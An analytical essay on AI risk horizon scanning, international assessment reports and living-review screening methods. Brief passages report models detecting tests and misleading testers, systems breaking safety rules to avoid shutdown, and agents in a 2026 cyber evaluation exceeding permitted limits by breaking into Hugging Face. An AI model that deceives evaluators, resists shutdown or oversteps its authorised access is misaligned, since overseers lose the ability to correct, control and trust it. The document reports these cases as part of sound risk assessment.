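Two of the best-known exercises on AI risk can help horizon scanners choose which issues to watch, but neither replaces the search for new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on emerging risks, but it synthesises existing research instead of searching for issues that nobody has raised. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to prioritise AI risks.

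Incident databases, which collect reports of harm or near misses involving AI, are another source for horizon scanning. The OECD's monitor automatically identifies AI incidents in news reports, and editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions from the public. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the 2026 safety report recommends incident reporting to gather more evidence.

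An incident is stronger evidence than a speculative paper because something has already gone wrong in use, but it is also a later signal. A database built from news reports will miss incidents that no journalist hears about. Totals are also easy to misread. If reported incidents double while use of AI triples, reported incidents per use have fallen by a third. A rise in reports may also only mean that more people are looking for incidents.

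Biosecurity shows how a stream of reports can lead to a decision. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System gathers online news and research about animal and plant diseases. Registered users promote the important items, discard the junk and write up to five briefings a week. Wintle and colleagues describe how the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began requiring decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. A single report of an AI agent misusing a common software tool could be just as useful if someone then asked who else runs that tool.

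### Tools for faster scanning

News sites often have no way to combine search terms or download results, so analysts run many searches one at a time and sort the articles on screen. Schmidt and colleagues built two free tools to speed this up. SCANAR sends a list of searches to Google News, removes repeated articles and sorts the rest by Google ranking, highest first. To filter items with AIDOC, the analyst marks at least three relevant ones, and AIDOC moves those with the most similar text to the top of the list. The analyst reads those, marks any new relevant ones and runs it again.

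The team tested AIDOC on 12 data sets from completed scans and four from systematic reviews, in which people had already labelled every item. They claim it could cut manual screening by about 65% while finding 95% of the relevant items. But that figure assumes the analyst stops exactly when 95% have been found, and in a live scan nobody knows when that is. With a statistical stopping rule, the reduction fell to about 20%.

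Results also varied widely between scans. The basic version of AIDOC saved 56% of the work on the trial registry entries about AI, but almost nothing on 1,262 news articles about quantum technologies. It did better on all four systematic review data sets than on any of the scans, perhaps because reviews have more sharply defined topics. A single analyst had labelled each scan, so the test measured how well the software reproduced one person's choices. It could not show whether those choices were right or what the original searches had missed.

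Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, argue more broadly that AI can help at every stage of a scan, though least in setting the scope, which depends on human values and priorities. Their paper is a narrative review that uses chatbot queries as illustrations. In 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot about types of early signal for disease outbreaks, and then about signals that an outbreak would spread further. The two answers were practically identical, although outbreaks and their spread can have quite different causes. The researchers expected new technology to overtake their examples soon, so this is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why they want people to check the output.

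### False alarms, repeated signals and private work

Most early signals turn out not to matter, so even a skilled scanner raises many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 signals matter, and a scanner flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 16 important signals and 98 unimportant ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If 100 of the 1,000 signals mattered, 47% of the same scanner's alarms would be real. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* likewise warns that the accuracy of disease alerts depends on how common the disease is. A low share of real alarms may therefore mean only that important developments are rare in the scanner's field.

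Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. If checking a flagged signal takes half a day, checking the 114 flags in the first case takes 57 working days. That may be worthwhile for 16 important warnings, provided that the checking happens before anyone alerts a minister.

Repetition makes weak signals look strong. One benchmark result can appear in a preprint, on a company's blog and then in a dozen newsletters, and a scanner who counts mentions will see a trend. Software catches only some of these duplicates. SCANAR treats two articles as the same only if their title and web address match, so the same story from two newspapers counts twice. It also ranks an article higher when several searches find it, which is a sensible guide to relevance but adds no evidence. People miss repeats too, and Sutherland's organisers found another overlapping pair only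 after the first round of scoring. Tracing each report to its origin and counting origins instead of mentions would avoid most of the problem.

Sutherland and colleagues also found that two of the 96 submissions had been written with generative AI. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. If many participants asked similar chatbots for ideas, a panel could receive the same suggestion from several people and mistake it for independent agreement.

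A more basic problem for scanners who rely on public sources is that those sources are incomplete. Wintle and colleagues point out that information can appear online late, sit behind a paywall or stay inside an organisation because it is commercially or politically sensitive. Keyword searches also require the searcher to have some idea of what to look for. In AI, many of the earliest signals come from developers' tests of unreleased models, which no search tool can reach.

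Participants in a scan can sometimes find information that software cannot, for example by asking colleagues about unpublished work. A panel on AI could also invite staff from AISI or METR, who test some models before release, though confidentiality agreements would limit what they could tell the group. These insiders could still rank an issue highly in a private vote without giving a reason, but the other participants could not check whether the vote reflected knowledge or only a strong opinion.

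## How periodic international reports are produced and updated

After a panel finds the relevant research, it has to agree on a text, and how long that takes depends largely on who can change the wording. Independent experts decide the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* and of reports by the UN's new scientific panel, while governments must agree to the wording of reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

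### From planning to release

Bengio and colleagues took about a year to produce the 2026 edition. They planned it from February to July 2025, after the first edition came out in January. They consulted widely, then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but this time they left those to other assessments. The 2026 edition added capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

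More than 30 people wrote the text, led by the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, representatives of 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers revised the text in response to the comments.

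The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes research published before December 2025. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced its release on 3 February, in time for a summit in India later that month. That left about nine weeks after the cutoff, a short time to finish a document that runs to 220 pages, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (Transformer, 2026). A study from late November is unlikely to have had as much outside scrutiny as one from the previous spring.

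### Who decides the text

The writers decide what the report says, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it as chair. Reviewers can point out errors, gaps and unclear claims, but the writers adopt only the comments they think appropriate.

Governments have no veto either. According to the website of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel, and these members gave only technical feedback. The UK has a larger role. Its government commissioned the report, and AISI houses the secretariat that provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. A host government could still influence a report through its budget or timetable, even without control over the text.

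Panel members who disagree with the writers can say so. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* sets out principles for the series, including acknowledging where and why experts disagree. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes an example from the interim report of May 2024. Ireland's representative published a brief dissent, concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative". This informed readers of the disagreement without delaying the report.

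Reviewers are not equally independent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on a draft that assessed their own products. They know things that outsiders don't, but they have reasons to prefer milder wording. Five of the civil society organisations had staff among the writers, so their comments were not wholly external. Publishing all the comments with the writers' replies would let readers judge how much influence each group had.

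### The Key Updates of 2025

Bengio and his co-authors introduced Key Updates because they thought a yearly report was too slow. They published the first update on 15 October 2025, nine months after the yearly report's first edition, and the second on 25 November.

The October update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. In an article published the same day, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. In another study, models had to reproduce real software vulnerabilities by writing a working attack on the first attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% over the same period. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) also lists early evidence that models may detect when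 someone is testing them and mislead the testers.

The November update covered safeguards and risk management. *Second key update* (2025), a summary of it by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that 12 companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, but that implementation was mixed and hard for outsiders to verify. It also reports that safeguards against misuse had improved, though sophisticated attacks still got past them. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* adds that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year.

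Each update covered only part of the subject. A minister who read only the October update would have learned that models were getting better at attacking software, but would have learned little about how well safeguards worked. The update on safeguards came six weeks later.

It is less clear how much review was cut for the updates. Bengio and his co-authors said the October update kept the report's standards, expert input and international backing. The Australian department credits its national panel member and four Australian organisations on the pages for both updates, which suggests that outsiders were still involved. But the team was preparing the full report at the same time, so the reviewers probably had less time for each update than for the combined draft.

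Readers got the October findings 16 weeks before the full report and the November findings ten weeks before it. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio calls the October update a bridge to the full report. An update nearer the middle of the cycle would have helped slightly more. If new results on capabilities appear at random times in a 13-month cycle, the average wait for the next edition is 6.5 months. An update after nine months reduces that wait to 3.7 months, and one halfway through would reduce it to 3.3. These figures exclude the time needed to write and review the update.

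The October scores soon went out of date. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 25% in October. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score went from about 25% to 88%. The FrontierMath comparison is rough because the two reports give different top scores for the start of 2025, about 10% in the October article and 19% for January in the UN report. They may have used different test runs or different parts of the benchmark, which could account for some of the apparent rise.

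As of early October 2026, the team does not seem to have published a Key Update since the 2026 edition. The Australian department still counted only the two from 2025 when it revised its pages on 1 June. The team may still publish more. If it waits as long as it did after the first edition, the next update will appear in late October or early November 2026.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must summarise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. They must present the result to governments at the Global Dialogue, and may also publish briefs on single topics.

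The panel covers more than the *International AI Safety Report* does, including the benefits of AI, human rights and the effects on culture. But its mandate excludes military uses, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

The members took office in February 2026, first met in March and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. To save time, they left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a similar order for smaller reports, with working groups releasing half-yearly and special reports as preliminary drafts, then finalising them after consulting a central expert committee.

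Publishing before consulting gets findings to governments sooner, but readers have to remember that the text may change. Diplomats may keep quoting a preliminary figure after the panel has corrected it. A dated list of changes in the next report would help them notice the correction.

#### What the panel includes

The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Co-chair Maria Ressa described a further test, telling reporters that the panel had deliberately been cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. Agreement within a panel of 40 is easier to establish than agreement among scientists generally, and the panel does not define how much agreement counts as broad.

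A high threshold for evidence keeps out claims that are soon disproved, but it also tends to keep out the newest results, because other researchers have not had time to check them. In a field where capabilities can double in four months, this adds a delay that no change to the publishing schedule will remove.

The panel can reduce the delay by reporting a finding as disputed, since its mandate includes documenting disagreement. For employment, it reports a relative fall of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Danish data. It concludes that research does not yet settle the question and lists employment among seven gaps in the evidence, along with economy-wide productivity, the environment and the effectiveness of governance measures.

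The panel sometimes presents an old capability result as a minimum. For example, it reports that AI agents outperform people on research engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks, and it tells readers to treat these results as a floor because models have improved since the tests. This is sensible for a skill that keeps improving, but it would not work for a safeguard, which may get stronger or weaker as defenders and attackers adapt.

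#### Independence and the next report

A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not settled how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The preliminary report does describe some protections. Members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, UN rules govern their conduct, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on matters of content. These are real constraints, but they are mostly promises and rules, and a report produced within three months gives outsiders little evidence that they work.

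The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. Its next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. The ten months between the preliminary report and the dialogue give the panel time for the outside consultation it postponed.

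### How the IPCC differs

The IPCC's scientists work in groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. They write a long report based on peer-reviewed research and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues say the whole process takes five to seven years.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
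|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | The writers, led by the chair | The 40 members | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summary |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Approve the summary line by line |
| Time to produce | About a year | Three months for the preliminary report | Five to seven years |
| Evidence | Published research, including preprints | Existing research, including preprints and company reports | Mainly peer-reviewed research |

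Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, because its representatives have accepted the wording. Pouget and colleagues credit this political support with helping the IPCC's conclusions pass directly into national and international policy. They also say that negotiation takes time and that political interests can weaken the text, especially where the science is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely future scenarios are. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

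This timetable would be too slow for an AI assessment. A panel whose five-year cycle ended in February 2026 would have planned its report in early 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The IPCC takes five to seven years partly because governments must approve its reports and partly because its authors have an enormous literature to assess. An AI panel might be able to negotiate a short summary every year, but the summary's most useful statements would concern uncertain and politically sensitive risks, where agreement takes longest.

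Two other UN-linked bodies give governments less control over the text. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, lets governments help set a report's scope and approve its summary, though the approval is usually less detailed than at the IPCC. It also accepts sources that have not been peer reviewed, including government reports and indigenous knowledge. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, lets governments supply data and review drafts but not approve them.

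The UN's AI panel most resembles UNSCEAR, which Pouget and colleagues thought was a poor model for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR avoids judging safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The AI panel covers a faster-moving subject and its mandate includes economic opportunities, so it cannot stay out of political disputes the way UNSCEAR does.

### Speed, independence and legitimacy

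After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues examined how to organise international AI safety assessments and concluded that no single institution could meet every need. At the time, the UN had not yet created its panel, and the *International AI Safety Report* had only a one-year mandate.

Their argument rests on conflicts between reasonable aims. A report needs political legitimacy, meaning that governments accept it as a fair basis for action. This requires many countries to take part and the report to cover what matters to them, which for many includes the economic benefits of AI. But a wider scope and more participants slow the work and create more disagreements. A narrow group of scientists can work faster and more freely, but countries outside the group may ignore its findings. Peer review adds rigour, but a report that relied on it would miss much of the latest research and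 companies' private data.

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce the first, a broad report published every few years, and would work closely with member states, roughly as the IPCC does. A separate body would publish the second, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year, and independent scientists would control the text. The two bodies could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues expected companies to be wary of sharing data with either body, so they proposed that trusted intermediaries collect the data and remove confidential details.

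They compared three possible hosts for the yearly report. "Robustness" means that political and commercial disputes would not disrupt the work.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

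No option is clearly best in the table, and Pouget and colleagues described its ratings as initial judgements. The International Science Council is a non-governmental body of scientific organisations from around the world. The OECD has long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but China could hardly join as an equal partner. The safety institutes have close contact with developers, but in 2024 only ten countries and the EU had committed to setting one up.

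Governments have followed only part of this advice. The yearly report on advanced AI continues, but its secretariat remains at AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, rather than moving to an international organisation. The UN chose a yearly report controlled by scientists over a slower one negotiated by governments. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. There are now two independent scientific reports, and governments have not approved the text of either.

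### One body or several

The obvious argument for merging the two is that they duplicate work. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Each report takes time these researchers could spend on the other or on their own work. A small government also has to read both reports and decide what to do when they differ. If it dislikes a finding in one, it can cite the other.

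Some of this duplication is useful. The UN panel's July report appeared five months after the *International AI Safety Report*, so governments got a new assessment sooner than either body alone would have provided one. Pouget and colleagues list shared experts as one way to keep two reports consistent. When the reports differ, governments may see that the evidence is unsettled, which a single negotiated text might have hidden.

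The UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, including on the evidence dilemma. This currently weakens another argument for having several bodies, that each can check the others. When both reports reach the same conclusion, readers need to know whether the UN panel examined the original studies, because the agreement adds little if the panel relied on the earlier report.

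Having more than one body also means that if a political dispute blocked the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report* could still appear. Another reason to keep a body outside the UN is that it could cover military uses of AI, which the UN panel excludes. The *International AI Safety Report* covers some related subjects, such as cyberattacks by state-associated groups and the development of biological weapons, but it is not a study of military AI.

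Legitimacy is the best reason to prefer the UN if only one body can survive. Its General Assembly includes almost every country, while most countries had no seat on the *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel. Pouget and colleagues preferred two reports but conceded that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable single option. But a report produced outside the UN can still influence it. As an example, they cited the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the UK government commissioned and the UN took up in its own work.

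The stronger case is for keeping both bodies but making them less alike. Both now publish yearly syntheses under scientists' control, so they compete for the same experts and readers. The UN panel could focus more on subjects that need many countries to take part, such as how well AI works in different languages, and leave frequent updates on frontier risks to the smaller team. That would bring the current arrangement closer to the one Pouget and colleagues proposed, without requiring either body to negotiate its reports line by line.

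### Checking the 2026 edition against later evidence

Eight months after the 2026 edition's release, some of its statements have held up better than others. Three of them, on the length of tasks, biological weapons and loss of control, show how much this depends on the kind of claim being made.

#### Tasks lasting hours by 2027

Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary that draws on the Guardian's coverage, gives the report's projection that AI systems could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the length of tasks they can handle kept doubling every seven months. This fits the report's estimate that in late 2025 AI could complete tasks of half an hour with 80% success. At that rate, the length would reach about six hours by the end of 2027 and 64 hours, or eight working days, by the start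 of 2030.

METR measured the best model at just over three hours in May 2026, so models reached tasks of several hours before 2027. Even allowing for METR's change of task suite, the projection now looks too slow. In July the UN panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months and included a chart showing 4.6 months since October 2024. At that rate, models would progress from three-hour tasks to tasks of three working days in about 14 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would take 21 months. Either would be well before 2030, though the trend may not last.

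The same passage of the report is less outdated on what AI can't do. According to Antena 3, the report described reliable automation of long or complex tasks as impossible at the time. The UN panel still lists complex, multi-step projects among the limitations of current systems. A model that succeeds four times in five on a three-hour task still needs supervision. The warning against treating task length as a measure of general reliability still applies, even though the seven-month rate is out of date.

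#### Barriers to biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues wrote that it remained difficult to assess how much material barriers still held back people seeking biological or chemical weapons. These barriers include the need for equipment and ingredients, which a chatbot cannot supply.

The UN panel's July report supports the same conclusion. The panel says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise people need to develop and use biological agents, but that how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. Expertise may therefore be a weaker barrier than it was, but it is still unknown how much the material barriers matter.

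This statement has lasted partly because it is a modest claim. Only a clear result, such as one from a controlled study of novices doing laboratory work with help from current models, could overturn it. For a minister who has to decide on safeguards now, it is useful to know that the uncertainty has persisted, but this doesn't help them judge how large the risk is.

#### Loss of control

The 2026 edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It said systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

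The UN panel was more worried in July. It warned that the risk of losing control grows significantly as agents gain autonomy, and that existing oversight could not adequately manage that risk. It reported growing evidence that agents violate instructions, including laboratory cases in which systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. The 2024 review that the panel cites on models that lie and cheat to avoid shutdown was already available when Bengio and colleagues wrote their report.

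A serious case has also occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to the agents and move to contain them, and during that time it did not know they had exceeded their permitted limits. The case does not meet the report's definition, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control, because OpenAI could still intervene once it knew.

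On this evidence, nobody has shown that the statement was wrong when the writers made it, and no public case since then fully meets their definition. But the reassurance is weaker than it was in February. For example, METR's reassuring judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only six months, which have passed. A reader in late 2026 can keep the definition and the warning about autonomy, but should not apply a judgement about 2025 systems to models released after the cut-off.

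## Continuously updated reviews and automated screening

A yearly report stays unchanged until the next edition, even after its authors learn that a statement no longer holds. Researchers who maintain a living review keep searching for evidence after they publish it, and revise the same text when new findings call for it. The Key Updates of 2025 were separate short reports, so readers had to work out which statements in the first edition still held.

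### How a living review works

Most experience with living reviews comes from medicine. Cochrane (2019), an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, has written detailed instructions for its authors. A review team begins with a protocol, a public plan that sets out the question, the search terms and the rules for later updates. It then publishes an ordinary review, called the baseline, and keeps it current. The table illustrates the steps that follow with an invented review of how well safeguards stop people from misusing AI models.

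| Step | What the team does | In the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing search | Runs the same search every month | Searches preprint servers, developers' reports and AISI's blog |
| Screening | Discards irrelevant papers | Keeps papers that test an attack on a named model |
| Data extraction | Copies the key facts into a standard form | Records the model version, the attack, the number of attempts and the success rate |
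| Appraisal | Judges how far a study's design could mislead | Checks who chose the attacks and who paid for the test |
| Update decision | Applies a rule set in advance | Publishes a new version if an attack beats a safeguard that the review called effective |
| Version history | Records what changed and when | Lists the last search date, the studies added and the conclusions changed |

The first four steps are the same as in any careful review. But here the team also commits in advance to a search schedule and an update rule, which makes it harder to put off an unwelcome study until a later edition.

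Each monthly search has one of three outcomes. If the team finds nothing relevant, the editor adds a dated note saying so. If it finds studies that are unlikely to change the conclusions, the editor notes how many are waiting, and the team adds them later. If a conclusion will probably change, the editor warns readers that an update is coming while the team revises the review. On topics with many new studies, a team can instead update on a fixed schedule, as the busiest Cochrane pilot did every four months.

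Cochrane gives no numerical threshold for an important change, because nobody has established one. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* lists warning signs from the Ottawa method, such as a major trial that contradicts the review, evidence of substantial harm, or a new treatment that is clearly better. A team reviewing AI safeguards could use close equivalents.

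These signs are less useful for a measure that keeps growing. For that kind of measure, a team could publish a new version whenever the measure has grown by a factor *k* since the last one. If the measure doubles every *D* months, the team would publish every *D* × log₂*k* months. With a four-month doubling time, that means a new version about every six months if the team waits for the measure to triple, or about every ten weeks if it waits for a 50% rise. The choice of threshold therefore also determines how much work the team takes on.

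### Which AI safety questions suit one

Cochrane once meant to update all its reviews whenever new evidence appeared, but it scaled back to updating every two years, and then to updating by need and priority (Garner et al., 2016, *When and how to update systematic reviews*). A living review concentrates limited effort on a few questions.

*Living systematic review* (Elliott, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) recommends continuously updating a review only when the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new research that could change the conclusions is likely to appear. Cochrane asks its teams to meet all three conditions.

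| Question | Matters for decisions? | Answer uncertain? | New evidence likely to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do safeguards resist skilled attackers? | Yes | Yes | Yes, often |
| How long are the tasks that leading models can complete? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many new models |
| How much do models help novices make biological weapons? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Can a developer recall an open-weight model? | Yes | No | No |

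The question about safeguards is the best candidate, since many groups publish tests and no single source gathers and appraises them. Task length also qualifies, but METR's tracker already supplies the newest figures, so a review would mainly add a comparison with other measures. For biological weapons, controlled studies take a long time to run and developers keep some results private. A monthly search would usually find nothing decisive, and an alert for a few expected studies would be nearly as useful. The last question meets only one of the three conditions, and a periodic report can answer it.

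The conditions rule out many questions in medicine, but the first two rule out few in AI safety, where almost every question that ministers ask is important and unsettled. A panel would have to choose mainly by how quickly decisive evidence arrives and how many reviews it can maintain.

The medical method also depends on the treatment staying the same, so that a reviewer can combine successive trials of a drug into one estimate. AI models are replaced, and an average over tests of a model and its replacement would not accurately describe either one. Cochrane asks teams to decide in advance what to do with "legacy" information, such as studies of a drug that has lost its licence. An AI team would need such a rule from the start, for example to report results by model generation and archive older ones.

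Cochrane tested its method only on reviews of treatments. The method is worth trying on safeguards, because studies of safeguards also test whether an intervention works. Questions about regulation are less similar to questions about treatments. Turner, Lavis and colleagues (2023), in *Living evidence and adaptive policy*, expect policymakers to benefit from living reviews, but concede that nobody has properly tested the value of these reviews for questions of governance, finance or service delivery.

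### Recall, precision and specificity

Monthly screening is tedious, so many teams use software to reject papers that are probably irrelevant. To test it, researchers run it on papers that people have already labelled. Each paper then falls into one of four groups. A relevant paper that the tool keeps is a true positive (*TP*), and one that it rejects is a false negative (*FN*). An irrelevant paper that it keeps is a false positive (*FP*), and one that it rejects is a true negative (*TN*). Three measures follow:

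*recall = TP/(TP + FN)*

*precision = TP/(TP + FP)*

*specificity = TN/(TN + FP)*

Recall and precision mean the same for a tool as for a search, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that the tool rejects. The earlier hypothetical search had 10,000 papers, 200 of them relevant. Suppose a tool with 96% recall and 95% specificity screens them.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
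| Tool keeps | 192 | 490 | 682 |
| Tool rejects | 8 | 9,310 | 9,318 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 192/682, or 28%. This is much lower than the other two figures, but people now screen 682 papers instead of 10,000. At 3 minutes per paper, screening time falls from 500 hours to 34. Reading the relevant papers at 2 hours each still takes 384 hours, so the total falls from 900 hours to 418. Better screening software could save little more, because reading takes up more than nine tenths of the remaining time.

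Precision also depends on how rare the relevant papers are, as with false alarms in horizon scanning. If only 20 of the 10,000 papers were relevant, the same tool's precision would drop to 4%.

### The papers that the tool misses

A screening tool learns from papers that people have already judged relevant, and it gives low scores to papers that look different. It may therefore miss the first paper on a new kind of attack, which may use words that no earlier paper used because the field has not yet agreed on a name. By the time the tool has learned the name, the finding is no longer new. Missing eight papers out of 200 in this way matters more than missing eight at random, because most of a random eight would repeat what the other 192 report.

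*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure. The reviewers used software that ranks papers by likely relevance, and tested it with four key papers they knew to be relevant. The first model, which relied on word frequencies, ranked one of the four several thousand papers down. They then switched to a neural network that compares the meaning of sentences, and it brought up the missing paper within the first two records. They blamed a bug in the first model, so the case does not prove that unusual wording was the cause, but it does show that a relevant paper can rank very low with one model and very high with another.

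Checking a sample of the rejected papers would probably not reveal the problem. In the invented case, a random 300 of the 9,318 rejected papers would include none of the eight about 77% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, people would have to check about 2,900 papers, more than four times the 682 that the tool kept. Using a second model of a different design or asking specialists what is missing would take less work, but neither helps if every model and every specialist misses the same paper.

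### What the tests of screening tools measured

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), a living review by a team based mainly at Lanzhou University in China, covers 24 studies that used or developed software for living reviews. It covers 34 tools, of which 12 worked without human intervention and 22 relied on people at important points. Mean recall was 96.24% across the nine studies that reported it, and precision ranged from 0.2% to 100% across the eight that reported it.

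The average is given to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. Each study counts equally whatever its size, the Lanzhou team used the midpoint where a study gave a range, and one of the nine studies measured data extraction rather than screening. A tool can also have high recall and still save little work. One study reported a recall of 100% with a precision between 0.2% and 8%, so at worst people read 500 papers to find one relevant one.

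The studies compared the software's choices with those of human screeners, often the choices made in an original review. As in the test of AIDOC, relevant papers that the software found but people overlooked were therefore not counted as successes.

The same difficulty affects a result from conservation. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) describes a system that collects papers from academic publishers, screens them and extracts data, using language models that run on the team's own computers. Compared with an earlier large review done by hand, the fully automated version had a recall of 97% and also found a significant number of relevant studies that the earlier review did not include. The working paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

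Those extra studies make the 97% harder to interpret. Suppose the manual review listed 200 papers, and the software found 194 of them plus 60 other relevant ones. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two overlapping counts by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 200 × 254/194, or about 262 relevant papers, of which the manual review would have found only 76%. But the estimate assumes that the papers people missed were no harder for the software to find than the ones they listed. If the manual review and the software both miss unusual papers, the true total is higher than 262 and the software's recall is lower than 97%.

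Neither result transfers directly to AI safety. Many of the tools in the Lanzhou review come from medicine, where authors describe trials in fairly standard terms. AI safety researchers use newer and less settled vocabulary, and much of their evidence is in blog posts and developers' reports that academic databases leave out. A screening tool cannot recover documents that the search missed, so if a search finds 80% of the relevant documents and the tool keeps 96% of those, overall recall is 77%.

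Slattery and colleagues' own search gives a more relevant but less encouraging figure. The automated part of their process, a database search followed by screening, found just under half of the documents on AI risks in their first version (21 of 43). They found another 13 by following references and citations, and experts suggested the other nine. The share might be higher for experimental papers, because they were looking for lists of AI risks, many of which were in reports and preprints.

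A panel could run a better test with papers it already has. It could train a tool on the references in one edition of a report, apply it to papers from the following year, and count how many of the next edition's references it finds. This would show how well the tool handles new vocabulary, which a test on a random mix of old and new papers would not show.

#### Publication is the slow step

Software helps least with publishing the update, the last step of the process. The Lanzhou team counted 18 tools for search and screening, 20 for extraction and appraisal, and 10 for analysis. Only one tool, RobotReviewer LIVE, helped with publishing.

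For its own review, the team searched up to 2 April 2025, arranged monthly alerts for new papers, and published the first version in 2026, more than nine months after the search. By the formula in the first section, a review that comes out every month but takes nine months to produce has evidence that is 9.5 months old on average. The average is eight months for a yearly report that takes two months to produce. A living review is therefore more current than a periodic one only if its team can also check and publish quickly.

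### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a living database of risks that other authors have described. In the March 2026 edition of their paper, Slattery and colleagues count 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

They searched one academic index and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024, using words such as "taxonomy" and "harm" together with terms for AI. With documents from references and experts, this gave 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 and left 9,343 unread under a stopping rule that required, among other conditions, 50 irrelevant records in a row. That condition is fairly weak evidence on its own, because 50 records in a row would all be irrelevant 36% of the time even if each had a 2% chance of being relevant. They reduced the risk of missing relevant papers by adding the other conditions, switching models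 and rechecking some of the papers they had rejected.

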